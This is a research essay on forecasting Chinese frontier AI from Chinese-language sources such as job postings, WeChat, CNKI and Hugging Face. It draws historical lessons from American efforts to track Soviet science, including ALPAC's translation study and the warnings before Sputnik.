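# Forecasting Frontier AI from Chinese-Language Technical Sources

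## Which Chinese sources carry news of AI progress, and what would count as a warning?

Forecasting Chinese AI from public sources is a branch of open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available material. Analysts look for signs of a new model before its release in what Chinese engineers and companies publish about their own work, including research papers, code, the models themselves, forum posts, interviews and job advertisements, a good deal of it in Chinese. The best-known failure came in January 2025, when the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released its R1 model and caught investors off guard, although Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* that "keen analysts" had watched the company from early on. Whether the information was public is therefore a separate question from whether anyone who mattered read it and believed it.

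### Who builds the models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence at a given date. American companies hold the very top, and commentators argue over whether the Chinese are weeks or months behind, as Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, observes. Gul's larger point concerns numbers. Three American companies contest the frontier, while in China dozens of firms turn out competitive models. Many of these are open-weight models, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, whether or not the company also publishes its data and training code. Seven developers come up most often:

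- DeepSeek began as a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. By October 2026 it was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes the Qwen family. Its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, features in 新华社's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026), the Xinhua news agency's review of November, for using 35% fewer tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) than its predecessor.
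- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has a research division called Seed. Its products include the Seedance video generator and the Doubao assistant, which passed 100 million daily users in December 2025 by the count in Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem*.
- Moonshot AI, a startup under Yang Zhilin, makes the Kimi models. In November 2026 it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model by parameter count according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).
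- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. It makes the GLM models and sells mostly to businesses and state bodies.
- MiniMax makes consumer products such as the companion app Talkie, and earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside China.
- Tencent, the owner of WeChat, released its Hy4 model on 4 November 2026 and promised the weights soon afterwards, as 高 (2026), in *科技要闻｜科技周回顾（11.2～11.6）*, reported.

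Gul calls the food-delivery company Meituan the most curious case and dates its entry into the AI race to June 2026, when it released LongCat 2.0. That date is at least about six months too late. Meinhardt and colleagues reproduced a ranking of open-weight models as of 4 December 2025, based on votes from users who compare answers, and an earlier Meituan model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, was level with several of DeepSeek's. This information was public and in English, yet Gul, a commentator on Chinese AI, still took the company for a newcomer.

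### Where the information appears

| Place | What appears there | Language | Can a foreigner search it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv, a free archive of papers | Research papers; technical reports, in which a laboratory describes a model's design, training and test scores | Mostly English | Yes |
| Chinese journals, through the CNKI database | Academic articles | Chinese, often with an English abstract | Less than before: CNKI restricted foreign access in 2022–23 |
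| GitHub | Code | English, some Chinese | Yes |
| Gitee, a Chinese counterpart of GitHub | Code | Mostly Chinese | Yes, in practice with Chinese keywords |
| Hugging Face | Model weights and descriptions | Mostly English | Yes |
| ModelScope, Alibaba's counterpart of Hugging Face | Model weights and descriptions | Chinese and English | Yes |
| Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | Long technical posts, insiders' comments | Chinese | In most countries |
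| Xiaohongshu, a social network | Short posts | Chinese | Yes, with an account |
| WeChat public accounts, publishing channels inside the WeChat app | Technology news, company notices | Chinese | Yes with an account, poorly without the app |
| Companies' careers pages | Job advertisements | Chinese, thick with English technical terms | Yes |

Chinese laboratories tend to write in English when they want foreign engineers to notice them and in Chinese when they address recruits, customers or one another. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, one reason for writing in English is that open release helps researchers gain credibility in the worldwide AI community. An analyst who reads only English will therefore see a lot of finished work but relatively little discussion of work in progress.

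A weekly digest of Chinese AI news gives a crude measure of the split between English and Chinese coverage. *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026) counted 89 English-language stories and 204 Chinese ones for the week to 12 September 2026. In the week of the October national holiday, the English count fell to 64 and the Chinese count to 68. The ratio is approximate because the totals depend on which outlets the feed collects, but Chinese stories made up most of the drop.

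Hugging Face has a Chinese counterpart, ModelScope, because the original is hard to reach from inside China. For *Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms* (2024), researchers spent eight weeks in spring 2024 asking 124,728 Chinese DNS servers, which turn site names into numerical addresses, to look up 61 AI-related domains. For Hugging Face, 97–98% of the answers were wrong. A Chinese company that posts a model there is therefore mainly addressing readers abroad, and users in China need ModelScope or a way around the block.

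Readers outside China, in turn, can be blocked from Chinese platforms by their phone numbers. Chinese law requires platforms to know who their users are, and a Chinese number is enough because telecom companies check identity papers when they sell SIM cards. Ju (2024), in *Blocked by Numbers*, tested 33 Chinese apps in 58 countries in March 2024. In 35% of the 1,914 combinations, users hit a hard barrier, either because the app was missing from the local store or because it did not accept the country's phone numbers. WeChat and Xiaohongshu had no such barrier in any country tested. Zhihu was open in most countries but largely closed in the Middle East, North Africa and South America. Users in the United States met few barriers of any kind.

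A WeChat article can be public and widely read without a Western analyst's usual tools ever finding it. For years, readers could find public-account articles only through the app's own search or through Sogou, a smaller search engine that Tencent controls. In 2021 the articles began to appear on Google and Bing, which BNN Bloomberg's *Google, Bing can now search WeChat content as Tencent opens up* interpreted as a change of policy. Tencent called it a bug and fixed it, as Deng reported in *Tencent fixes WeChat bug that exposed some social media content to Google*.

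Job advertisements are among the easier sources to use. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026), in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, collected them from the careers pages of six laboratories, and remark that one DeepSeek posting contains so much English that a reader without Chinese can follow it. They also note that Western observers usually rely on technical papers, news reports and the social network X, and have rarely used job postings. Stock-exchange filings, which carry legal liability, are another source for Z.ai and MiniMax, which both trade in Hong Kong according to *Valuation*, a June 2026 list of what the laboratories are worth.

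Some of this access is shrinking. MERICS (2024), a German institute that studies China, warned that the authorities were publishing less and pressing private data providers to shut foreigners out. Brussee (2026), in *Conceptualizing the reverse great firewall*, tested all 13,508 official Chinese government websites from 14 countries and found more than half unreachable. About 10% of the sites blocked foreigners deliberately; Brussee attributes the remaining 40% mostly to poor network connections. The motive for the blocking matters here because Chinese officials name foreign open-source intelligence as one of the dangers. But the losses fall on government notices, company registers and journals. Laboratories announce models elsewhere, and those that want developers abroad to adopt their models have a commercial reason to keep the announcements accessible.

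### What counts as a warning

A leading indicator is something observable before a release that makes a particular outcome more likely. The outcome has to be specific because a new Chinese model is nearly always about to be released. *DeepSeek and Xiaomi Lead China's AI Push With 16 New Models* (Ishtiaque, 2026) counted 16 new Chinese models in September 2026. The article ran on a cryptocurrency news site and the figure may be rough, but the order of magnitude is believable. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) reported that DeepSeek, MiniMax and ByteDance all released something on Friday, 31 July 2026. A prediction of "a new Chinese model within the month" would therefore almost always be right, but it would not be informative.

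Governments and investors want to hear about capability jumps, which are rarer. A capability jump is a release that moves a laboratory, or a country's best model, clearly closer to the frontier than its earlier pace implied. Even identifying one after the fact requires a common scale, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from dozens of tests. Predicting one requires an indicator with a track record, which four measures describe.

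- Lead time is the interval between an indicator becoming public and the event it pointed to.
- A hit is an indicator that the event did follow, within a period the analyst fixed in advance.
- A false alarm is an indicator that appeared without the event following.
- The base rate is how common the event is in general, before anyone considers a particular case.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst watches one laboratory for 1,000 days and counts a signal each time an unknown model's name appears in a public code library. The analyst decided beforehand to call a signal a hit if a release follows within 30 days. In that time, there are ten signals and the laboratory releases ten models.

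| Signal (day) | Release (day) | Result | Capability jump? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 62 | Hit, lead time 22 days | No |
| 118 | – | False alarm | – |
| – | 150 | Release without signal | No |
| 205 | 214 | Hit, lead time 9 days | No |
| 260 | 289 | Hit, lead time 29 days | No |
| 330 | – | False alarm | – |
| – | 371 | Release without signal | Yes |
| 440 | 443 | Hit, lead time 3 days | No |
| 470 | – | False alarm | – |
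| – | 560 | Release without signal | No |
| 610 | 628 | Hit, lead time 18 days | Yes |
| 700 | 712 | Hit, lead time 12 days | No |
| 730 | – | False alarm | – |
| – | 850 | Release without signal | No |

Six of the ten signals were hits, with a median lead time of 15 days. Whether 60% is good depends on the base rate. No two releases fell within 30 days of each other, so 300 of the 1,000 days had a release in the following 30 days, and a date picked at random would have been a hit 30% of the time. Ten random dates would produce six or more hits only about one time in twenty, so the result is decent evidence for the signal given so few cases.

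If the analyst relaxes the rule to 60 days after seeing the data, the signals on days 118 and 330 become hits and the score rises to eight out of ten. But the base rate doubles to 60%, and ten dates picked at random would score at least eight hits about one time in six. The higher score is therefore weaker evidence that the signals predict releases. Watching all of China instead of one company causes the same problem. With 16 releases a month, the base rate is close to 100%, and even a meaningless signal will almost always count as a hit.

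The last column shows that two of the ten releases were capability jumps and that the signal preceded one of them. Ten dates chosen at random would catch at least one of the two jumps nearly half the time. So a signal can be a fair guide to whether a model is coming without having been shown to predict whether it will be a capability jump. Ten releases are too few to settle the question, and real laboratories do not produce many more than that before their habits change.

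### Four different forecasts

An analyst might be forecasting whether a release is coming, when it will come, how capable the model will be, or what the laboratory intends. These forecasts are worth separating because success at one carries over to the others less than one would think.

The advance announcement of ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 was right that the model was coming but wrong about when. On 23 June 2026, Tan Dai, who heads ByteDance's cloud business and is in charge of selling the model, announced it at a company conference and expected it in early July, according to DoNews' *视频生成大模型 Seedance 2.5 将于 7 月初发布* (2026). ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) gives the actual launch date as 31 July, so the announcement had a lead time of 38 days, but its expected date was at least three weeks too early. A report the day before the launch gave the exact date, as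 the dated headlines in DoNews' *Seedance2.5* show. Tan's description of the product, which included 30-second clips in one pass and up to 50 pieces of reference material, held up well.

General capability is harder to announce than video length. The figure that most often reaches the press before a release is the number of parameters, which can mislead because many Chinese laboratories use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the model's parameters works on each piece of text. Total size therefore overstates the computation used. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters but activates as few as 8 to 16 billion per token, according to Peng. China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview has about half as many in total and activates about 17 billion, according to Chi and Xu (2026) in *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*. Test scores are a better guide, but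 the developer usually publishes them itself when it releases the model. Meinhardt and colleagues cite the US government's AI testing centre, which found that many leading models perform differently in independent tests than in their developers' own results.

Intentions are harder still to forecast, partly because nobody can say when such a forecast should be judged. In August 2026, TechNode's *ByteDance reorganizes Seed foundation-model team amid reported 5 trillion-parameter model plans* (2026) covered one reported plan. In November, 钛媒体's *曾妍的新论文，就是字节“10万亿”路线图* interpreted a new paper by Zeng Yan, a rising ByteDance researcher, as the company's roadmap to 10 trillion parameters. Neither number came from a company announcement. At a scholarship ceremony on 5 December, Zhu Wenjia, who works on the later stages of training ByteDance's models, warned that shortcuts taken now could make it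 hard to approach the upper limit of intelligence. *事关AI大模型，字节罕见发声！* (王, 2026) treated even this limited comment as a rare disclosure by the company.

Even a clear public statement can become outdated. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's most vocal advocates of keeping models proprietary, but in June 2025 Baidu publicly released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models.

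## How well did the West follow Soviet science, and did translation help?

The American effort to keep up with Soviet science is the best-documented attempt to follow a rival's research across a language barrier. According to a 1948 study, one-third of non-English scientific papers were in Russian, and the Communist Party had told Soviet scientists to publish in Russian. Very few English-speaking scientists could read it. In 1947 only 17 American high schools taught the language, according to Physics Today's *Cracking the code of scientific Russian* (2017), which summarises a history by Michael Gordin of Princeton.

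### Courses, computers and translated journals

Some universities tried teaching scientists to read Russian. Many scientists thought this would be far easier than learning the language properly, because scientific prose uses fewer verb tenses and a limited vocabulary. George Znamensky began a weekly seminar at MIT in 1942. In 1958 the chemist Irving Bengelsdorf taught a 12-week television course intended for about 250 scientists in upstate New York, and more than 10,000 people watched regularly.

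In 1949, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation suggested that computers could translate Russian articles by treating them as English in code. On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM publicly demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences into English on an IBM 701, with operators entering the sentences on punch cards. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules of syntax, and Hutchins (1996) notes in *ALPAC* that it was built to handle a restricted set of sentences. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, expected mass translation of scientific Russian after a few more years of concentrated effort, but it took decades.

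Publishers meanwhile paid people to translate. In 1955 the American Institute of Physics, with a government grant, began publishing the main Soviet physics journal in English from cover to cover. Subscribers liked it, but the Russian original grew from 1,500 pages a year to 4,500 by 1965, and the institute could not keep up. By 1968 it had handed all its translated journals to a commercial firm, Consultants Bureau, which paid translators $4 per thousand words when the usual rate was $12.

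From 1957 the federal government also had the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS). Its translators were mostly chemists, physicists, economists and other specialists who knew a foreign language and worked part-time at home. They produced 38,000 pages in the first 16 months and 273,449 in fiscal year 1964, though the scientific and technical share fell from about 70% to 35%. Agencies ordered what they needed, and officials who spotted a foreign article of wider interest could also submit it for translation. The system therefore relied on someone noticing an article before it was translated.

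### What the translations were worth

In 1964 the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation wanted to know whether to keep funding research on machine translation. The National Academy of Sciences set up a committee, known as ALPAC, under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), is famous for ending most American funding of machine translation for some twenty years. The first half, which covers human translators and their readers, is more useful than the second for anyone asking what translation does for an analyst.

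The committee found no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. JPRS had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee also contacted 45 information offices that had earlier told Congress a lack of translators limited their work. Of the 25 that replied, nine still said so, and seven of those blamed a lack of authorised positions. Only one reported that it could not find qualified people.

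The committee worried more about too much translation. Its main evidence was a 1962 study in which referees for American medical and biological journals judged translated Soviet articles as if they were new submissions. They would have accepted 31% of 36 physiology articles, 23% of 41 biophysics articles and 76% of 25 articles on cancer. They thought another eight of the biophysics articles would suit a different American journal. This is weaker evidence of waste than the committee thought, because nobody ran the same test on articles that American journals had already published, so we can't tell how many of those would have passed. The cancer figure also suggests that the quality of Soviet work varied widely by field.

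A letter from a Defense Department research organisation is more persuasive. Its staff complained that routine translation covered many articles in their area that were not worth translating, while the articles and patents they asked for came too slowly. Poor selection caused both the excess and the shortage. A survey of American chemists also pointed to selection as the problem, since twice as many wanted individual translations on request as wanted whole journals.

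Delay was the other common complaint. Journals that the National Science Foundation supported came out 15 to 26 weeks after the translators received the original, and production took about half of that time. JPRS promised 50 pages in 15 days. The Air Force's machine translation system, whose output human editors had to correct, took 109 days on average and 44 for urgent documents. It also cost more, at $36 per 1,000 Russian words before overheads, against roughly $22 at JPRS. Unedited machine output was quicker to produce but hard to use. In one test, people reading it in physics texts were 21% slower and scored 29% lower on comprehension than readers of a human translation.

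For people who needed Russian papers regularly, the committee preferred that they learn to read them. Several studies found that a scientist needed 200 hours or less to gain an adequate reading knowledge of Russian in their own field. Learning only to identify interesting articles took 16 to 32 hours of classes. The committee's own cost estimates support its preference more strongly than it spelled out. It assumed an analyst who cost $16,000 a year with benefits and read 1,000 words of Russian a day. Two hundred hours of that analyst's time would be a one-time cost of about $1,800, while having JPRS translate the same reading would have cost about $4,800 every year. This comparison leaves out tuition and assumes, optimistically, that a beginner reads Russian as fast as English, but the gap is large enough that correcting for both would not close it.

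Two remarks in the report bear directly on forecasting. Officials told the committee that the use of translations was "analyst-limited", meaning that nobody would be free to read additional ones. The committee also noted in passing that even the best translation is useless unless the reader understands the subject and can compare the paper with other work. A reader could have a correct English version of a Soviet paper and still not know whether the result was new.

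I only partly agree with the committee. It concluded that translators were already covering all Soviet literature for which there was "any obvious demand", and it thought it decisive that no intelligence organisation was asking for more money. But people cannot ask for a paper they do not know exists. A count of physics abstracts that the committee cites shows how this could happen. Russian papers made up 14% of 3,000 entries in the English-language *Physics Abstracts* and 24% of 350 entries in its Soviet counterpart. Soviet indexers may have favoured Soviet journals, but the English index probably also missed some Russian papers. Hutchins adds that the committee looked only at what the American government needed from Russian texts.

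Some specialists avoided the problem by reading everything in a narrow field. In 1966, William Kautz of the Stanford Research Institute surveyed 763 Soviet works on switching theory, the mathematics behind logic circuits. A year later, Kautz and Levitt (1967) set out to cover all published Soviet literature on error-correcting codes in *A Survey of Progress in Coding Theory in the Soviet Union*, a 158-page report for the Air Force. An expert who has read the whole of a field can tell which results are new and which are missing, which a reader can't learn from a requested translation or a translated journal. But this takes a great deal of expert time, and the expert has to choose the right field beforehand.

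### The warnings of Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched the first artificial satellite, Sputnik 1, on 4 October 1957, shocking the American public. A year later, some radio amateurs told the science writer Willy Ley that their Japanese counterparts had known about the launch in advance. Ley searched the press to see how much of a surprise it should have been. The Space Review's *The Sputnik non-surprise* lists the seven reports he published in *Galaxy* magazine in November 1958. Several mention the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme from July 1957 to December 1958, for which both superpowers had promised satellites.

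| Date | Outlet | What it reported | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 1955 | *Aviation Week* | Soviet engineers think they can build larger satellites than those in the Western press | 704 days |
| 29 October 1956 | *Aviation Week*, from *Moscow News* | Professor Georgi Pokrovsky gives a size, weight and orbit | 340 days |
| 2 June 1957 | *New York Times*, from *Pravda* | The president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences says the rockets and instruments exist | 124 days |
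| 9 June 1957 | *New York Times*, from *Literaturnaya Gazeta* | Dogs are training for rocket and satellite flights | 117 days |
| 20 June 1957 | *New York Times* | Soviet scientists expect several satellites during the Geophysical Year | 106 days |
| 29 July 1957 | *Aviation Week* | The satellites will fly at a steep angle to the equator | 67 days |
| 3 August 1957 | Reuters | The head of the satellite programme describes a three-stage rocket, a dawn launch and a 90-minute orbit | 62 days |

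All seven reports were in English. Where the source was a Russian newspaper, a journalist had already translated it, so the language barrier cannot explain why the public was unprepared. The Space Review attributes the shock to disbelief, since most Americans thought of the Soviet Union as a backward farming country. The reaction to a bigger claim supports this explanation. In late August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile, a rocket powerful enough to launch a satellite. Most of the American press ignored or dismissed the announcement.

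Pokrovsky's forecast looks the most impressive of the seven, because he gave numbers that anyone could check.

| | Pokrovsky, October 1956 | Sputnik 1, October 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Diameter | 61 cm | 58 cm |
| Weight | 45 kg | 83.6 kg |
| Orbit | 300 by 1,300 km | 228 by 947 km |

The diameter is nearly right, the weight is about half the real one, and the highest point of the orbit is more than a third too high. But the agreement is largely luck, because nobody had planned a small satellite when Pokrovsky's article appeared. A Western analyst who believed the article would have been wrong about the Soviet plan. The real figures and the history of the plan come from Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year*, which draws on declassified Soviet documents. The official project in October 1956 was a scientific laboratory weighing 1,000 to 1,400 kg. It was running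 late, and the rocket engines were weaker than the designers had hoped. At the end of November one of the engineers, Mikhail Tikhonravov, suggested to the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, that they first launch something of thirty kilograms or so.

Ley collected hits and did not look for false alarms, a weakness one would expect from section 1. Soviet scientists also made statements that suggested a later launch. In April 1956 Leonid Sedov, who chaired the Soviet commission on space travel, said the satellites might not be ready during the Geophysical Year. On 30 September 1957, four days before the launch, the CIA reported a Soviet scientist's remark that the satellite was still undergoing tests. Sedov was a public figure, but nobody on his commission had any direct connection with the missile programme. According to *Sputnik remembered* (Siddiqi, 2017), Korolev flooded the Soviet press with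 speculative articles on space travel to win support from his own government. Such articles would have appeared whether or not a rocket was nearly ready.

Even so, by the summer of 1957 the public evidence justified a confident forecast that the Soviet Union would try to launch a satellite during the Geophysical Year, but not a forecast of the month. The Soviet government itself had approved a launch for April or May, but then the first three test flights of the rocket failed. A Soviet magazine for radio enthusiasts printed the satellite's frequencies months ahead. That may be how the Japanese amateurs knew, although this is unclear from Ley's account.

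American intelligence followed the Soviet satellite program much better than the public did. A Moscow evening newspaper announced Sedov's commission on 16 April 1955, and a CIA summary for senior officials covered it five days later. In December 1955 the agency estimated that the Soviet Union could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 it said the Soviets could do so that year. These dates come from *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article in the CIA's own journal. The agency has an interest in defending its record, but the documents the article quotes date from before the launch. The analysts combined public statements with secret sources, including photographs from U-2 spy planes, so open sources explain only part of their success.

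President Eisenhower received these warnings and believed them. He did not think it mattered much who went first, and in 1955 his administration had chosen a scientific satellite that would not be ready before 1958 over an Army proposal that could have flown a year earlier. Herbert Scoville, who ran the CIA's scientific intelligence, later taught new officers about Sputnik as a case where "we guessed right, but still did not succeed". He complained that the agency had few hard facts and had failed to present its estimate in a way that made anyone act.

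### Plans mistaken for achievements

The CIA's analysts also read too much into Soviet remarks. At a 1956 conference, Soviet delegates spoke of launching 12 to 14 satellites, and the analysts worked out that the Soviet programme might be twice the size of the American one, but it had only four satellites. A delegate at the same conference joked, or perhaps warned, that American radar would spot the launch within minutes. The analysts took this to mean that the satellites would fly from Kapustin Yar, the missile range that the radar watched, but the launch site was Tyuratam, far away.

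Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, led to a larger overestimate. In the Soviet Union the term also came to cover computing, automation and artificial intelligence. The official line in 1950 was mockery. Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union* (2015) describes how Boris Agapov, science editor of the Soviet *Literary Gazette*, scorned American enthusiasm for computers. A decade later the Party had adopted cybernetics as the way to run a planned economy. In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger Jr., an aide to President Kennedy, warned the president's brother Robert that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring a tremendous advantage, and that by 1970 self-teaching computers might be managing whole complexes of Soviet industry. This did not happen, and Soviet leaders never funded the national computer network that the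 plan required.

Schlesinger was right about the Soviet ambition, but he mistook a programme that officials had announced for one that engineers could deliver. The CIA's specialists were more careful. In a mid-1960s report on Soviet artificial intelligence, they wrote that researchers had barely scratched the surface of the field and that nobody could yet evaluate its potential. They added that if machines could improve decision-making, a centralised system like the Soviet one would benefit particularly. That was reasonable, but an alarmed reader could easily overlook the condition.

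### Soviet readers of American sources

Soviet engineers read the American press too, and one of their mistakes helped to produce Sputnik. In September 1956 the US Army fired a Jupiter C missile from Florida in a test unrelated to satellites. Korolev heard a garbled account that described it as a failed satellite launch, and he cited this in January 1957 when he asked his government to approve the small satellite. Days before the launch, he noticed that an American delegate at a Washington conference would give a paper called "Satellite Over the Planet" on 6 October, the planned launch date. He suspected that the Americans had timed the paper to accompany a launch of their own. KGB representatives told him they had not, but he brought Sputnik forward by two days anyway.

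Georgy Flyorov drew a better conclusion from less evidence. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside cause, and the American journal *Physical Review* published a short notice. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and he noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that the work had become secret. He was right, as the Americans had begun to hold back fission papers in 1940. In April he wrote to Stalin urging him to build a uranium bomb.

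Flyorov noticed the gap in the journals because, as a specialist, he knew which people should have been publishing and on what. The gap would not have stood out in the same way to a translator or a general analyst. The silence alone could not rule out an innocent explanation, since the war had moved many physicists to other work such as radar. His letter was also not the first warning, because Soviet spies had obtained British plans for a bomb in 1941.

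An article in Air & Space Forces Magazine tried the same kind of inference on Soviet rocketry. Soviet writers wrote confidently about long-range rockets from December 1953 to March 1954, then went quiet until the spring of 1955. The article suggested that Soviet leaders might have had second thoughts or that the programme might have run into problems. But on 20 May 1954, two months into the silence, the Soviet government formally ordered Korolev's bureau to build the missile that later carried Sputnik.

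## What do analysts miss today when they rely on translations?

ALPAC's analysts waited weeks for an English version of a Soviet paper. Today a reader can paste a Chinese article into a free program and get the English in seconds, which removes most of the cost and delay. But this helps only with articles the reader already has. Before a Chinese document can change a Western reader's mind, the reader must be able to open it (access), somebody must pick it out from everything else (selection), the English must match the Chinese (translation), and the reader must understand what the writer meant (interpretation).

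Losses compound across the four steps. If, hypothetically, each step lost a fifth of the useful material, about 41% would get through, and a perfect translation program would raise that only to 51%. The real proportions are unknown, and they surely differ between a research paper and a forum post.

### Access

On 1 April 2023, CNKI, which holds an estimated 90% or more of the scholarly publications published in China, cut off foreign access to part of its collection. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal 'damages knowledge'* reported that the cut covered dissertations, conference proceedings, statistical yearbooks and the population census, and attributed it to an apparent directive from the security services. Kyoto University Library (2023) mentioned only dissertations in its notice to readers, and attributed the cut to China's rules on sending data abroad,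 which had taken effect seven months earlier. Ordinary journal articles stayed open to foreign subscribers.

Analysts still miss Chinese dissertations. The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023) described a master's thesis that no account outside China could download. A thesis can run to a hundred pages and describe equipment and failed experiments that the student's published papers leave out. Those details would be useful to an analyst studying what a university group was doing before its members joined an AI company, but translation software can't help without the text. The analyst could go to a Chinese library instead, but Semafor's *Western scholars are worried China just got harder to study. Here's why* reported that such travel had become much harder.

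Company records also became harder to access. In April 2023 the corporate database Qichacha began asking users for a Chinese phone number. A commission that advises the US Congress had cited Qichacha in reports on China's space programme and its corporate credit system. Outsiders therefore lost an easy way to check those reports, as well as a source for new ones. Some of the material is still available for a fee. Axios' *China data brokers find opportunity amid growing restrictions* (2023) reported that open-source intelligence companies were treating the restrictions as a business opportunity.

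For AI forecasting, the most serious loss of Chinese sources concerns the army. On 8 February 2025 China's internet regulator issued rules that ban people from posting undisclosed military information, including defence-industry secrets. Morris (2026, *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*) argues that the authoritative texts on Chinese military doctrine were already becoming scarce or out of date. As a result, outsiders know little about how the army plans to use AI in a war, even if they know a good deal about the models it could use.

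Material inside apps is a milder problem for an American analyst, who mainly needs to know which WeChat accounts to follow. Foreign reporters used to do some of this work for English readers. In March 2020, after the United States limited the staff of Chinese state media there, China expelled American reporters of the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*. Some kept covering China from Taipei or Seoul. A reporter in Taipei can read a Chinese interview with a laboratory's founder as easily as one in Beijing, but can't easily meet the founder's engineers in person.

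### Selection

*Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data* (Arnold, Boisson and colleagues, 2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and the software company Amplyfi, provides the best measurement of what analysts miss when only some documents are selected for translation. The study collected 235,000 Chinese-language documents, mostly from 2017 to 2020, and nearly half came from the technology news site 36Kr. One program picked out the names of organisations, and a second looked for sentences that described an organisation as active in AI. Together they produced about 30,000 names.

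Chinese speakers then checked 3,156 of these names by hand and found 888 distinct companies. They looked the companies up in two commercial databases that investors and researchers use, Crunchbase in English and PEData in Chinese.

| | Crunchbase | PEData | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the database (of 888) | 768 | 786 | 857 |
| Of these, with an AI label or description | 134 | 140 | 184 |

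Nearly all the companies were in the databases, but a search for "AI" would have found only a fifth of them. The researchers drew 40 companies at random from the 704 without an AI label and judged that 28 had meaningful AI activity. Allowing for the small sample, this suggests that about 380 to 580 of the 704 were AI companies, and that the databases had labelled between a quarter and a third of the AI companies in this group.

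The definition was broad enough to include Sichuan Changhong, an unlabelled company that had put voice control into a television. But another unlabelled company, Yunmu AI, would count under any reasonable definition, because its core business was analysing video with deep learning.

The gap came from relying on labels that others had attached to companies, often before those companies took up AI. Language does not explain it, since the Chinese database did no better than the English one. Arnold and colleagues note that a company with many products is less likely to get an AI label, and firms of this sort have since surprised people, such as Meituan and the hedge fund behind DeepSeek. The databases have probably improved since 2021, now that so many companies advertise their AI, but an analyst who watches a fixed list of "AI companies" can still miss the next such firm.

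Searching the original Chinese also took extra work. Of the 3,156 names the programs proposed, 72% were duplicates, products or something else that was not a separate company, and people who read Chinese had to remove them. Newer models would do better. But the ALPAC committee's remark that the use of translations was "analyst-limited" still applies, because cheap translation produces more English than anyone has time to read.

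Human selection is also slow. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, posted its *Research Report on Governance Modernization in the Digital Age* (2023), which covers the use of large AI models in government, on its website on 4 February 2024. CSET's English version is dated 11 June, 128 days later. American physicists waited about as long for translated Soviet journals in the 1960s. The delay may not matter much for a policy report, but a sign that a laboratory will release a model in three weeks would be useless by the time it was translated.

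### Translation

Two recent tests by Chinese companies measure how well programs translate difficult Chinese. *DiscoX* (Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2025), from ByteDance and Peking University, uses 200 long texts, including academic papers, news and specialist documents. Each translation starts with 100 points, 60 of them for accuracy, and loses between 2 and 50 for each error. *HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), from Tencent, uses 10,000 sentence pairs from 12 fields, including finance, law, military affairs and technology, and a model grades each translation out of 100. Both tests also cover translation into Chinese, but only translation into English matters here.

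| Test | Program | Score into English |
|---|---|---|
| *DiscoX* | GPT-5 | 84.5 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.2 |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 67.0 |
| | Google Translate | 46.5 |
| *HardMTBench* | GPT-5.5 | 91.4 |
| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.9 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 |
| | Microsoft Translator | 77.8 |

The two scales differ, so an 84 on the first can't be compared with a 91 on the second. Within each test, the gap between a leading general-purpose model and a conventional translation service is large, and it grows as the sentences get harder. Microsoft Translator trailed GPT-5.5 by five points on short, general sentences and by fourteen on the hard ones. An analyst who reads Chinese sites through a browser's translation button may be using the weaker kind of program without thinking about it.

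A professional human translator scored 80.2 in *DiscoX* across both directions, against 76.7 for GPT-5. GPT-5 translated far better into English than into Chinese, so the gap may be smaller for a Western reader, or there may be none. The tests also make the models look worse than they are on ordinary text, because Zhao and colleagues kept only texts on which two leading models had each failed at least eight specific checks, and Li and colleagues chose the hardest sentences from a much larger pool. Newer models have come out since.

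However, the graders were programs too. Zhao and colleagues' grader agreed with human experts 80% of the time about which of two programs translated better into English, but only 55% of the time about individual texts. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 46 to 74 when they changed the grader and gave the translating models more detailed instructions at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the instructions. The ranking of the programs is more trustworthy than any one score.

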